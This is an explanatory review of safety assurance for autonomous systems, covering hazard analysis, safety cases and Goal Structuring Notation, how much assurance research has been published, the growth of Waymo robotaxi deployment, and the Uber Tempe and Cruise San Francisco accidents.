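# Research on the safety assurance of autonomous systems, and why it lags deployment

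## What is safety assurance, and what changes when a system makes its own decisions?

Safety assurance is the work of establishing justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe, both before and during its use. The discipline developed around reactors, aircraft, railways and chemical plants, where a trained person was usually in charge of the machine. An autonomous system is one that can make decisions without direct human control, and much of the discipline's standard practice predates such systems.

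*Analysing the Safety of Decision-Making in Autonomous Systems* (Osborne, Hawkins and McDermid, 2022) describes small robots that safety engineers at the University of York have been developing to carry packages around a three-floor university building. Someone requests a robot and loads a package, and the robot drives itself to the recipient, opening doors and using the goods lift through the building's management system. A central server assigns the jobs, but each robot controls its own movement. These are ordinary tasks, but a robot could still knock somebody over while doing them.

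Hazard analysis is the systematic search for ways in which a system could contribute to harm. For example, the robot and a person may arrive at a blind corner at the same moment. From each hazard, engineers derive safety requirements, which are testable statements of what the system must or must not do to control the hazard. One of the York requirements is that the robot slow to 0.25 metres per second when approaching a blind corner. A safety case is the structured argument, with supporting evidence, that the robot is safe for this use in this building. Certification is a separate step in which an authority, or a body it has authorised, formally approves the system as meeting stated requirements.

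An "acceptably" safe system still carries some risk. British regulators ask for what is "reasonably practicable", and *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002) explains that the greater the risk, the more money an employer should expect to spend on controlling it. The acceptable level of risk is less settled for autonomous systems. York's *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an acceptable definition of "sufficiently safe" exists, and notes that people may not tolerate the same risk from an autonomous system as from its human-run equivalent.

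### How engineers assure conventional software

The process starts with the whole machine and works down to the code. Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, in *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, found the same few principles underlying the many industry standards. Analysts first look for system-level hazards with techniques such as fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an unwanted event to the combinations of failures that could cause it. At this stage they treat the software as a black box and ask how it could contribute to each hazard. The answer must be specific enough to give engineers a requirement they can design for and test. A general demand for correct software does little to prevent "key bounce", for example, a fault in some infusion pumps in which the software read one keystroke as several, so that a nurse who entered 10 millilitres an hour could get 100.

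Engineers then break each requirement into more detailed ones until programmers can implement them, and trace each one back to its parent. Even when the trace is complete, the detailed requirements can fail to capture what the designers intended. On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain. Its designers had wanted to stop the spoilers and thrust reversers from deploying in the air. The software treated the aircraft as on the ground if, roughly, each of the two main landing gear carried more than 12 tons or the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots, and the reversers specifically required the weight condition. The pilots had banked the aircraft against a crosswind that turned out to be a tailwind, so the weight came down on one side only, and the wheel on that side slid over the wet runway without spinning up. Neither condition was met, so the software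 kept the spoilers and reversers from deploying, as specified, and the pilots had no manual override. Two of the 70 people on board died.

The next step is verification, which means gathering evidence that the software meets each requirement. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, hold that testing is not enough on its own. Practitioners usually combine it with expert review and, for critical parts, mathematical proof. They also have to look for hazards that the design itself has introduced. In 2005, the crew of a Boeing 777 out of Perth received false warnings and the autopilot behaved dangerously because of an accelerometer that had failed four years earlier. The software had correctly switched to a back-up, but a restart cleared the record of the fault, and when the back-up also failed, the software went back to using the broken sensor.

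The more of the risk that rests on software, the more evidence is needed that the software is safe. Hawkins and colleagues compare the Boeing 777 with the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Loss of the 777's primary flight computers could mean loss of the aircraft, so the computers' makers had to supply triple redundancy and mathematical proofs. At Sizewell B, a separate hard-wired system backs up the computerised protection system, so the software needs less evidence.

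Three standards make this routine in industry. IEC 61508 covers electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in any industry. It sorts safety functions into four integrity levels. At the highest level, a function in continuous operation must fail dangerously less than once in 100 million hours. DO-178C covers software aboard aircraft. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, accepts it as one way, but not the only way, to show compliance (*Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )*, 2017). ISO 26262 covers electrical and electronic systems in series-production road vehicles, except mopeds (ISO, *Road vehicles*, 2018). ISO describes it as the adaptation of IEC 61508 to that sector.

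The standards define criticality differently. In IEC 61508 it depends on how much risk reduction a function has to deliver, while in the DO-178 family it depends more on the severity of the outcome. ISO 26262 also includes controllability, roughly whether the people involved could still avoid the harm, which is a poor fit for a car with no driver. Hawkins and colleagues found a weakness common to all three. Hazard analysis of the software itself was the least discussed part, because the standards place safety analysis at the system level and require software developers to show that the software meets the requirements they are given.

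### Safety cases and Goal Structuring Notation

Safety cases came out of British industrial regulation, usually after a disaster. The Windscale reactor fire of 1957 led to the country's first Nuclear Installations Act and a nuclear inspectorate (NEI Magazine). Under the 1965 Act, every nuclear plant needs a licence, and an adequate safety case is one of the standard licence conditions. After explosions and leaks in the 1970s, chemical manufacturers had to write a safety report on their own major hazards from 1984. The offshore oil industry followed only after 167 men died on the Piper Alpha platform in 1988. Lord Cullen's inquiry made 106 recommendations. The first, quoted in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018), was that operators should have to submit a safety case for each installation. Regulations to that effect followed in 1992. A 1996 revision of the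 Ministry of Defence's safety standard made safety cases an essential part of buying equipment.

The idea behind them is that whoever creates a risk should have to explain how they control it. Older rules often prescribed the solution. Wilkinson cites a 1965 regulation that barred the use of a power press after its tools were set until an appointed person had tested every safety device. A goal-setting rule specifies the result and leaves the method open, which suits new technology better but requires the operator to argue that its method is safe. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) reviewed practice in six British industries and reported criticism that safety cases had at times encouraged a "tick-box" approach, although Cullen had wanted them to assure the operators first and the regulator second.

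Long arguments are hard to check in prose, so in the early 1990s researchers at York devised Goal Structuring Notation, a way of drawing them. In the current definition, SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), a rectangle holds a claim, which the notation calls a goal. A parallelogram holds the strategy that links a goal to the goals beneath it, and a circle refers to an item of evidence, or "solution". Solid arrows mean "supported by"; hollow ones tie a claim to its context and assumptions. For the delivery robot, one branch with three levels of claim might look like this, with indentation in place of arrows:

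- Goal G1: The robot is acceptably safe to use in this building.
  - Context C1: The building's floors, doors, lift and occupants.
  - Strategy S1: Argue over each hazard in turn.
    - Assumption A1: The hazard analysis found every credible hazard.
    - Goal G2: The risk of collision at blind corners is acceptably low.
      - Goal G3: The robot slows to 0.25 metres per second before every blind corner.
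        - Solution Sn1: Speed logs from trials at each corner.

Whoever draws an arrow is asserting that the lower items are enough to establish the upper one. SCSC states that the notation only documents an argument and does not establish that the argument is true. It does help a reviewer find specific steps to challenge. For example, G3 may not establish G2, because somebody might leave a bag against a desk and create a blind corner that no trial covered. The whole branch also depends on A1, which is an assumption.

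### Sense, understand, decide, act

Osborne and colleagues complained in their paper of a "dearth of research" on the safety of autonomous decisions and proposed a method for analysing them, Decision Safety Analysis. The method assumes that any autonomous system repeats four steps: it senses its environment, understands what the sensors report, decides how to respond, and acts. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) uses a barometer to illustrate the difference between the first two steps. Air pressure is a sensed property, while altitude is a derived property that the system has to work out from the pressure and corrections for the weather. Sensed and derived properties together make up the system's model of the world, which limits how well informed its decisions can be.

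A robot under remote control and an autonomous one can share the same sensors and motors. The difference is in the middle two rows.

| Step | Robot with a remote operator | Autonomous robot |
|---|---|---|
| Sense | Cameras and range sensors | Cameras and range sensors |
| Understand | The operator watches the feed and sees that a box blocks the corridor | Software builds a model of the corridor that includes the box |
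| Decide | The operator chooses to go round it | Software chooses whether to continue, slow down, go round or stop |
| Act | Motors | Motors |

Conventional software sometimes makes decisions, but it follows rules that a person wrote in advance or offers suggestions that a person oversees. Assuring those decisions was therefore mostly a question of human factors, such as whether the operator had the right training and procedures, whether somebody was supervising, and whether the display was accurate. These measures have no counterpart in a robot that selects its own action. Engineers have to specify what a safe decision is, derive requirements for the software that makes it, and produce evidence that the software meets them. Osborne and colleagues conclude that safe decision-making becomes "a purely technical issue" once the human is removed.

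"Purely" goes a little far, since a person still loads the York robot's packages and other people leave bags in its way. But the main point stands, and it reveals how operators used to deal with whatever the designers had failed to foresee. People know that a wet floor is slippery and that others come round corners, so engineers never had to write this down as a requirement, but someone has to for the robot. Autonomy can also add new causes to old hazards, as when a robot fails to detect a glass door. The 2022 paper attributed much of this to the narrowness of machine intelligence, which is a weaker premise now that general-purpose models exist. A more capable machine would still need evidence that its decisions are safe, though, and the operator's training record can no longer provide any of it.

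### Autonomy is not the same thing as machine learning

A system can be autonomous without machine learning, in which developers train a program on data instead of writing out its rules, although the two are often discussed together. McDermid and colleagues count London's Docklands Light Railway as an autonomous system. It needs no machine learning because physical barriers keep people off the track and signalling controls the traffic. Osborne and colleagues accept that classical safety engineering is adequate for railways of this kind. Machine learning can also be used where a person still makes the decision, as when a trained model marks suspicious areas on a scan for a doctor to judge. *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi, 2025) accordingly refers to machine-learning components in systems "with different degrees of autonomy".

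Autonomy and machine learning cause different problems for assurance. Autonomy removes the person who used to catch mistakes. Machine learning breaks the chain from requirement to code, because the developers never state the task directly and there may be no line of code that implements a requirement such as "detect a person at the corner". A delivery robot can have either problem without the other. Its designers could hand-write the rule for choosing between stopping and going round, and train only the part that recognises obstacles. The second problem would then affect the understand step but not the decide step.

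### The operational design domain

The railway also shows how much a system's safety depends on where it operates. A system's operational design domain, a term from the car industry, is the set of conditions in which it is meant to operate and for which its engineers argue that it is safe. The railway's domain is narrow and well fenced. York's engineers call their description of these conditions the operational domain model, to cover robots and ships as well. For the package robot, the model would include the floors, the lift, the people and the furniture.

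It is difficult to decide how much detail a description of the environment should include. In the York guidance, Hawkins and colleagues point out that listing "walls" and "doors" is not enough for an office robot. The description must also include their material, because lidar, which measures distance with laser light, may fail to detect translucent ones. For an autonomous shuttle in a pedestrian area, the description must list "children" and "adults" separately. But each extra attribute multiplies the combinations that analysts must consider, and too many make the analysis intractable. Hawkins and colleagues accept that no exhaustive list of scenarios is possible for an open environment such as a city street.

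The safety argument for autonomous operation applies only inside the domain, and it is only as good as the description of that domain. Engineers also need to show that the system can recognise the domain's boundary and stay safe if it crosses it. *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025) describes gaps in assurance that engineers would have to close before AI-based systems matched the integrity of conventional safety-critical ones. An assurance gap here is the difference between the confidence required for a use and the confidence justified by the available argument and evidence, so even a robot that has never hurt anybody can have a large one.

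## How much research has been published?

Osborne and colleagues say in their abstract that there is little research on the "safety analysis and assurance of decision-making for autonomous systems". They narrow this claim later in the paper, acknowledging "a lot of work" on implementing and verifying autonomous decisions but reporting that they found very little on safety analysis or on ways to reduce the hazards it identifies.

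Osborne and colleagues use the example of a driverless shuttle at a British roundabout, which shows how implementation, verification and safety analysis differ. Implementation would be writing or training the software that decides whether to enter, and verification would be checking that software against a requirement, such as never entering while a cyclist is coming from the right. Safety analysis comes before both, because someone has to work out which decisions would be dangerous. Pulling out in front of the cyclist is an obvious danger, and a less obvious one is braking hard when there is no cyclist, so that the car behind hits the shuttle. A proof that the shuttle always gives way would not reveal the second hazard. Osborne and colleagues thought that research on autonomous decisions typically assumed people already knew what safe behaviour was.

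They also limited the claim to systems that operate without human oversight in surroundings too complex for classical methods, so research on driverless railways does not contradict it. They considered several established techniques for hazard analysis and concluded that engineers did not yet understand how to apply them to a machine's decisions.

The claim is not based on a measurement. The three researchers give no search terms, databases or number of papers examined, and their reference list has 20 entries. Their knowledge of the field is some evidence for the claim, but a systematic search would be a better test.

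### How many papers deal with assurance?

Silva Neto, Camargo and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Assurance of Artificial Intelligence-Based Systems*, ran such a search in the same year. On 26 August 2022 they queried five academic databases for work whose title, abstract or keywords contained a term such as "hazard analysis" or "safety case", a word such as "method" or "framework", and a term for AI. After they removed duplicates, 5,090 references remained. That number greatly overstates the literature, because 4,112 of them turned out to be irrelevant once the reviewers read the titles, abstracts and keywords. The other 978 fell into one or more of five groups:

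| Subject | References |
|---|---|
| AI as a tool for analysing the safety of other systems | 414 |
| AI in safety-critical functions, with no evidence of a safety assessment | 487 |
| Safety assurance of AI in safety-critical functions | 329 |
| AI in highly automated industry | 32 |
| AI in security functions that could affect safety | 29 |

The rows add up to more than 978 because a reference could belong to several groups. The second and third rows show that more references described AI in a safety-critical role with no sign of a safety assessment than dealt with assuring the safety of AI. Some of those systems may have had an assessment that the abstract didn't mention or that nobody published.

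The reviewers then read all 329 assurance references in full and scored each from 0 to 6 for what it contributed to the topic. They gave 144 of them a score of 4 or more, and 115 a score of 0 or 1. They had also put 73 of those 115 in another group, and had kept them in this one only because the abstracts did not rule them out. Without those 73, about 250 papers remain.

Of the 329, at least 273, or 83%, appeared between the start of 2016 and the search, a period of less than seven years. The first appeared in 1994, the next not until 2003, and no year before 2016 had more than four, so at most 56 can date from before 2016. The yearly figures from 2016 on are less reliable. Silva Neto and colleagues give 84 for 2021 and project 72 for 2022, but call the difference a 10% fall when it would be 14%, so at least one of the numbers is wrong. On any reading, the York researchers were writing at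 or near the field's busiest time up to then.

The total depends on how the reviewers searched. They excluded preprints, which are papers posted before peer review, because they doubted the quality of such papers. Their search also required a term for AI, so it could have missed a hazard analysis of a robot with hand-written decision rules. An earlier review by Wang and Chung, which they discuss, used simpler search terms and accepted preprints. It started from 3,087 papers and found only 92 potentially relevant.

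There is less research on safety cases, and its rapid growth came later. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) reviews 112 studies. Few date from before 2020, and the number grew modestly from 2021 to 2023 and sharply from 2024. Preprints make up 35 of the 112, so a review using Silva Neto's rules would now miss nearly a third of this work. The review covers AI systems in general, so the recent growth may not be in research on robots or vehicles.

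Part of the safety-case literature concerns assurance case patterns, which are reusable templates for safety arguments. *A PRISMA-Driven Bibliometric Analysis of the Scientific Literature on Assurance Case Patterns* (Odu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) covers 92 peer-reviewed studies, found by searching five databases and then following citations. The studies date from January 2003 to October 2023, or between four and five a year. They deal with conventional systems as well as autonomous ones, although the review found new patterns emerging for systems that use machine learning.

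The car industry uses the term "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF, for safety from hazards that can arise when nothing has broken, such as a car braking for a shadow. It covers unsafe decisions by a working system, the limits of sensors, and foreseeable misuse by people. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) began with 1,014 search results and kept 51 papers from 2018 to 2023. It describes the extensive and systematic literature on the subject as limited.

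The count is probably too low. The search required both a specific phrase for automated driving and the name or number of the standard, ISO 21448, and it did not include Scopus or Web of Science, two of the largest databases. The standard came out only in 2022, after a preliminary version in 2019, and researchers who studied the same hazards earlier would have had no reason to use its terms.

### A dearth or a "vast and fragmented" literature?

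A 2024 survey in *ACM Computing Surveys*, on AI in safety-critical industrial and transport systems, called the literature "vast and fragmented". There were nearly a thousand relevant references by 2022. This doesn't contradict the York claim, which was about a small part of one row in the table above. Most of the rows would fall within the survey's scope, because it included AI that helps human safety engineers as well as AI that controls a machine.

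Fragmentation also helps explain why specialists could see a dearth of research in a growing field. By 2022, Silva Neto and colleagues could list fifteen earlier reviews that related safety to AI. Several covered only cars, one covered ships, one dealt with fault trees and another with neural network testing. Relevant work can also be hard to find because it uses different terms. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* added seven papers by hand after its automated search missed them, partly because some predated the current vocabulary.

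This fragmentation weakens the York claim a little, because research scattered across industries and under different names looks smaller to anyone who searches only one industry or name. But most of the papers in the large totals are not about the safety analysis of decisions.

### What share of AI research is about safety?

Researchers have published tens of thousands of articles on AI safety in the broadest sense. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses a trained classifier to find safety articles in a large research database. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 articles released between 2018 and 2023, or about 2% of all AI research. The previous edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, reported about 30,000 for 2017 to 2022, also 2% of the total. The number of safety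 articles rose by half between editions, but their share barely changed because the rest of AI research grew as well.

The 2026 edition moved the period to 2019–2024. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* gives no new total for safety, but the accompanying country tables allow an estimate. ETO attributes 11,829 safety articles to the United States, or 21% of the world's output, which implies about 56,000 in all. For AI as a whole, it attributes 459,932 articles to China, or 25%, which implies about 1.8 million. Safety would then be about 3% of AI research, though this is approximate because the percentages in the tables are rounded.

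Part of the apparent rise from 2% to 3% may come from changes that ETO made to its database between the editions. Growth rates within the new edition are not affected by those changes, and they also show safety research growing faster than AI research as a whole in all nine countries that appear in both tables. Safety articles with American authors grew by 66% from 2019 to 2024, against 35% for American AI research in general. In China, the figures were 365% and 119%.

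Little of this research is safety assurance in the engineer's sense. ETO defines AI safety research as work on getting AI systems to do their intended job "with minimal adverse side effects" in real-world conditions. The definition includes testing and verification, but also explainability, bias, fairness and the training of users. The earlier edition highlighted clusters of safety research that included data poisoning and gender bias. The São Paulo reviewers had found 329 assurance references by August 2022, about 1% as many as the 30,000 articles ETO counted for 2017 to 2022. This comparison is only good to an order of magnitude because the methods differ so much.

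The definition also makes an article less likely to count if its main contribution is to reframe a problem or define questions for later research, as some conceptual papers on assurance do. The labels are imperfect too, because ETO's staff trained the classifier with simple rules, mostly keywords, and accepted rules that were right at least 74% of the time.

ETO's *Documentation* also warns that the data omit unreleased research, and that companies and armed forces may never write up theirs. When ETO added autonomy as a topic in 2026, it counted about 23,000 articles from 2019 to 2024, with 165% growth, and found Bosch, BMW and Honda among the most prolific corporate publishers. Such companies probably also have safety analyses that they do not publish. ETO reports autonomy and safety as separate topics and does not say how many articles belong to both.

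At the main machine-learning conferences, safety makes up a larger share of papers and has grown much faster. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted 55,794 papers between 2019 and 2026, not counting NeurIPS 2026. A language model checked every title and abstract and classified 2,328 of the papers as AI safety. Their share rose from 0.3% (nine papers) in 2019 to 1.0% in 2022 and 8.3% (999 papers) in 2026. The biggest jump was from 1.5% in 2023 to 4.2% in 2024.

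The conference count also divides the safety papers into 17 subdomains, none dedicated to assurance or safety cases. The largest is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, with 657 papers, followed by training models to follow human intentions, with 457. Monitoring has 53. Some assurance research may have been placed in a separate class for truthfulness, reliability and explainability, which is not included in the 8.3%.

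The 3% and 8.3% figures use different definitions, denominators and periods, so they don't show that the conferences focus on safety nearly three times as much as the rest of the field. ETO counts an article on gender bias in face recognition as safety research, but the conference count puts it under ethics and fairness. The denominators differ even more. Medical applications make up roughly a tenth of ETO's AI research, and an article that applies a standard neural network to X-rays would seldom get into ICML. The 3% is an average over six years, while the 8.3% is for the latest year, after a steep rise.

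A more basic problem with using the conference figures to assess the York claim is that safety engineers mostly publish elsewhere. Osborne and colleagues presented their method at SAFECOMP, a conference on computer safety, and Patel and colleagues published their review through SAE, the vehicle engineers' association. A hundred more papers like these would not have changed the conference count, and the rise to 8.3% could have happened without any new hazard analysis of a robot.

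### Is research on decisions scarce?

The compilers of the large counts did not separate research on decisions from research on perception, so their totals can't show whether research on decisions is scarce. Müller, Jung and colleagues provide better evidence in *Safeguarding autonomous systems*. They searched two databases for papers from January 2016 to April 2020 with terms for autonomy and safety in the title or metadata, selected 204, and discussed 40 of those in detail. Ground vehicles had attracted the most research, and the most studied problem in that area was planning safe actions, especially to avoid collisions. Safe decisions were therefore already a popular subject two years before the York paper.

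The individual papers fit the York description quite well, though. Konda and colleagues worked on proofs that a vehicle stays safe in a traffic circle, much like the roundabout in the York example, and assumed that the position and speed of every other road user were known exactly. Vaskov and colleagues computed provably safe paths in real time, in a version that assumed static obstacles. Pecka and colleagues used a cautious simulator to limit what a learning robot could try, and assumed that the simulator never classified an unsafe plan as safe. All of them started from a fairly simple idea of safety and looked for software that would satisfy it. Their results would be useful to an engineer who already had the right requirements.

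Müller and colleagues also describe two exceptions, both papers from 2019 that used Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, a technique that looks for commands which would be unsafe in some circumstances. Yan and colleagues used it to search automatically for the causes of unsafe commands in fully automatic systems, and Valdez Banda and colleagues applied it to an autonomous ferry. The reviewers objected that both relied on a fixed and manageable set of scenarios or hazards, which an open environment does not provide. Given these papers, "very little" is a fairer description of the published research than "none". The proportion of such papers among the 40 may not match their proportion in the literature, because the reviewers dropped papers whose approach they had already covered.

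The São Paulo review contains indirect evidence of growing interest in decisions. The share of its highly rated papers that dealt with reinforcement learning rose from below 6% in 2019 to above 38% in the first eight months of 2022. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. It is mainly a way to train a system to act, so much of this work must concern decisions in some form.

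It does not follow that the papers analysed hazards. Silva Neto and colleagues found five main approaches to assurance in the literature:

- extensive testing of the AI as a black box
- a "safety envelope" that restricts its outputs to a set known to be safe
- designs that fail safely
- explanation of the model's inner workings
- a systematic process over the whole life of the system

The safety analysis of decisions is meant to supply the definition of failure needed for a test and the boundary of an envelope. Only the last of the five approaches has an obvious place for this analysis.

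More recent work on robots shows a similar balance. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in embodied AI (AI that acts through a physical machine), treats planning and decisions separately from perception, because a planner can choose an unsafe action even when perception is correct. The remedies it describes include safer forms of reinforcement learning, components that monitor a system as it runs, and control barrier functions, which are mathematical constraints that keep a machine within a set of safe states. Researchers have studied control barrier functions widely, but they don't protect against hazards that nobody thought to include, and the survey lists incomplete constraints among the reasons planners go wrong.

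Research on the assurance of AI-based systems has not been sparse since about 2016, even if it remains a small part of AI research. Research on autonomous decisions is not sparse either, if that includes planning, control and verification. The narrower York claim, that little research addresses how to work out which decisions are hazardous and what to require of the system, was probably right in 2022. The evidence for it is the judgement of three specialists and a modest sample of papers that mostly took the definition of safety as given. It is harder to say whether the claim still holds. Finding out would require counting how many planning papers derive their safety requirements and how many assume them.

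## How far has deployment run ahead of assurance?

Robotaxis are the clearest case of autonomous systems in everyday public use. The largest operator in the United States is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo had 4,488 driverless vehicles in November 2026 and had just recalled all of them. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) puts the service in 15 American cities. The forecasting site FutureSearch quotes a company spokesperson's figure for November of "over half a million trips each week". That is consistent with a state regulator's data in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026), which show 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or about 357,000 a week.

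The software in these cars selects each action, with no driver and nobody steering remotely. When it is uncertain, it can stop and request advice from a remote employee. The cars are still autonomous in the sense used here.

Other sectors are more mixed. *Evolving Perspective of Safety, Reliability, and Security of Autonomous Systems* (Morozov, Grimstad and colleagues, 2025) summarises a 2024 workshop at which thirty specialists from 11 countries agreed that warehouses had made great progress with mobile robots. Amazon announced its millionth robot in mid-2025, but many of its robots follow centrally planned routes on floors closed to people, so a count of robots overstates the number of autonomous systems. Pavement delivery robots are closer to the York package carrier. Starship, one of the larger operators, reported having more than 2,700 in late 2025. They drive themselves most of the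 time and call a remote person when stuck.

Delivery drones also operate at scale. Zipline, a drone delivery company, made its millionth commercial delivery in April 2024. Nick Tudor, writing in the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Safety Systems* (2025), says that current systems need a person to oversee autonomous operations. He adds that the supervisor can do little once the radio link fails, and that the aircraft's own software then determines where it goes. Designers therefore need evidence about the software's decisions even when a person supervises the drone.

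The workshop's maritime examples were single vessels, including the Estelle, a Stockholm ferry whose operators hope to move from assisted to fully autonomous sailing. Airliners still carry pilots. The main exception in passenger aviation is EHang's EH216-S, a two-seat aircraft that flies without a pilot while staff monitor it from the ground. China's regulator certified it in 2023.

### Has research kept pace?

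Waymo's growth is the easiest to trace because its recall filings list how many vehicles they cover. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, covered 1,212 vehicles running software older than the release of 7 November 2024. That number is a fair proxy for the fleet at the time. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, the notice that opened an inquiry in October 2025, NHTSA estimated the fleet at 2,000 vehicles. The fleet later reached 4,488, about 3.7 times its size two years earlier. Rides grew at least as fast, reaching 15 million in 2025, more than triple the 2024 total.

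The share of papers on safety at the main machine-learning conferences only about doubled between 2024 and 2026, and few of the safety papers involve vehicles.

Research may not need to keep pace with the number of cars. An analysis of how a car should behave at a blind junction covers 4,000 cars as well as 1,000, provided they run the same software. Engineers need new analysis when the cars go somewhere new. Waymo went from 11 cities in April 2026 to 15 by late October, by FutureSearch's count, and also took passengers on freeways. Each such step enlarges the operational design domain and adds hazards that engineers have to consider.

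A larger fleet encounters rare situations more often. A situation that one car meets once in ten years will occur about once a day in a fleet of 4,000, and every car running the same software may respond to it in the same wrong way. Stumpf, in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, relays a report that the company wants 20,000 cars within 14 months. A fleet of that size would meet the same situation about five times a day.

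### Does deployment outrun assurance or wait for it?

Burton and colleagues, who described the assurance gaps of AI-based systems, also observe that large-scale deployment has been slower than expected. Müller and colleagues call safety a bottleneck in the introduction of autonomous systems. They rely partly on a 2018 observation that industry used few such systems relative to the interest in them, and they name safety as one of the reasons. Both remarks fit poorly with the complaint that deployment has outrun research. If missing assurance kept autonomous systems out of service, few would be in use without it.

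Differences in who has to prove what before a system starts work may reconcile the two views. In aviation, a lack of assurance delays deployment, because a passenger aircraft needs a certificate before it carries anybody. Tudor points out that large aircraft have long had a detailed certification specification, while drones had no equivalent until recently, and that trials still have to take place in airspace closed to other traffic.

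American cars face no comparable federal hurdle. Manufacturers certify their own compliance with vehicle standards, which do not cover how an automated driver should behave. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (July 2026) reported that NHTSA was beginning to develop such requirements, with tests for "behavioral competencies". The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, hoped to finish before the end of President Trump's term. By July 2026, Waymo had been providing half a million rides a week for about four months.

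The contrast between cars and aircraft holds only partly. California requires permission to deploy autonomous cars. Its motor vehicle department issued deployment permits to Waymo and its rival Cruise in September 2021 (California DMV, 2021), and both companies also needed authorisation from the utilities commission to carry passengers commercially. EHang's certificate shows that compulsory approval doesn't necessarily keep pilotless aircraft on the ground.

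Morozov and colleagues attribute the rapid spread of warehouse robots to clearly defined tasks in controlled surroundings. Safety is also easiest to argue in those conditions. Still, the robots often halt when a person comes near, which disrupts the work. This evidence suggests that assurance was easy in warehouses, not that operators skipped it.

Deployment can also be slow for reasons unrelated to safety. The workshop participants doubted that full autonomy on roads would be profitable and questioned who would fund the infrastructure. Alphabet's "Other Bets" division, which includes Waymo and some smaller businesses, lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million. A company with less patient owners might have stopped expanding because of such losses.

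Compulsory approval probably explains much of the difference between aircraft and cars. But whether approved systems are safe depends more on what evidence the authority requires. Of the two best-known accidents, one happened in a state that required no permit and the other in a state that had granted several.

### Tempe, 2018

Uber moved test cars to Arizona in December 2016, after California revoked their registrations because the company refused to apply for a testing permit. One of the cars, a modified Volvo with a human operator in the driving seat, killed Elaine Herzberg on the night of 18 March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the software did.

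The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, ample time to stop. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the label changed, it ignored her earlier positions when predicting where she would go next, so it repeatedly failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing the road away from a marked crossing.

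The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, but took no action for the next second. Uber's engineers had built in this delay, which they called action suppression, because false alarms had been making the cars brake hard. The delay was meant to give the system time to confirm the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the operator got no warning until it ended, 0.2 seconds before impact. The car was still travelling at 39 miles an hour when it hit her.

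In the four-step model, the early errors were in understanding, and the last one, the delay, was in deciding. The delay is more instructive for assurance because Uber chose it deliberately. Uber had reduced the hazard of needless braking by accepting a larger hazard of late braking, and it relied on a person to compensate. It had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving, so that the two systems wouldn't interfere with each other.

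The operator was looking at a phone. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, Uber's poor oversight of its operators, and Arizona's weak supervision of testing. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division and no dedicated safety manager. The previous autumn it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, and its managers rarely reviewed the recordings from the cameras inside the cars. A safety case that relied on the operator would have needed evidence that operators stay alert for hours with almost nothing to do, which there was strong reason to doubt.

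Uber suspended road tests for nine months. When it resumed in Pittsburgh, it had removed the one-second delay, put a second person back in the car, left the Volvo's emergency braking on and begun to set up a safety management system. It sold its self-driving unit in 2020. Testing across the wider industry barely paused. In October 2018, seven months after the accident, *California Will Allow One Company to Ditch Humans for Self-Driving Cars* (Coren, 2018) reported that the state had cleared Waymo to test with nobody at the wheel, while 60 other companies held permits to test with safety drivers.

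### San Francisco, 2023

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, had broader permission to operate than Uber ever had. In August 2023 California's utilities commission allowed it to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October a human driver struck a woman crossing a street in the city centre, threw her in front of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car braked hard, hit her and stopped.

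If the Cruise car had stayed where it was, people would probably remember the collision as one that a human driver had caused. Instead it set off again and dragged the woman about 20 feet. She was seriously injured. In its recall notice to NHTSA, Cruise said the software had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision and had therefore tried to pull over. Pulling over is sensible after a minor side collision, but it is about the worst choice when a person is under the car. A human driver who had just hit somebody would normally get out and look.

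Pulling over was a safety measure. Engineers call the state that a vehicle should reach after a fault a minimal risk condition, and for a car in traffic this often means stopping at the side of the road. Whether that is the least risky option depends on circumstances that the car has to assess correctly. Hazard analysts would need to treat the fallback as one more decision and identify when it could hurt somebody, including after a collision that has disabled the sensors or made them unreliable. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and updated the software to keep the car stationary after this kind of collision, which suggests that the missing requirement was simple.

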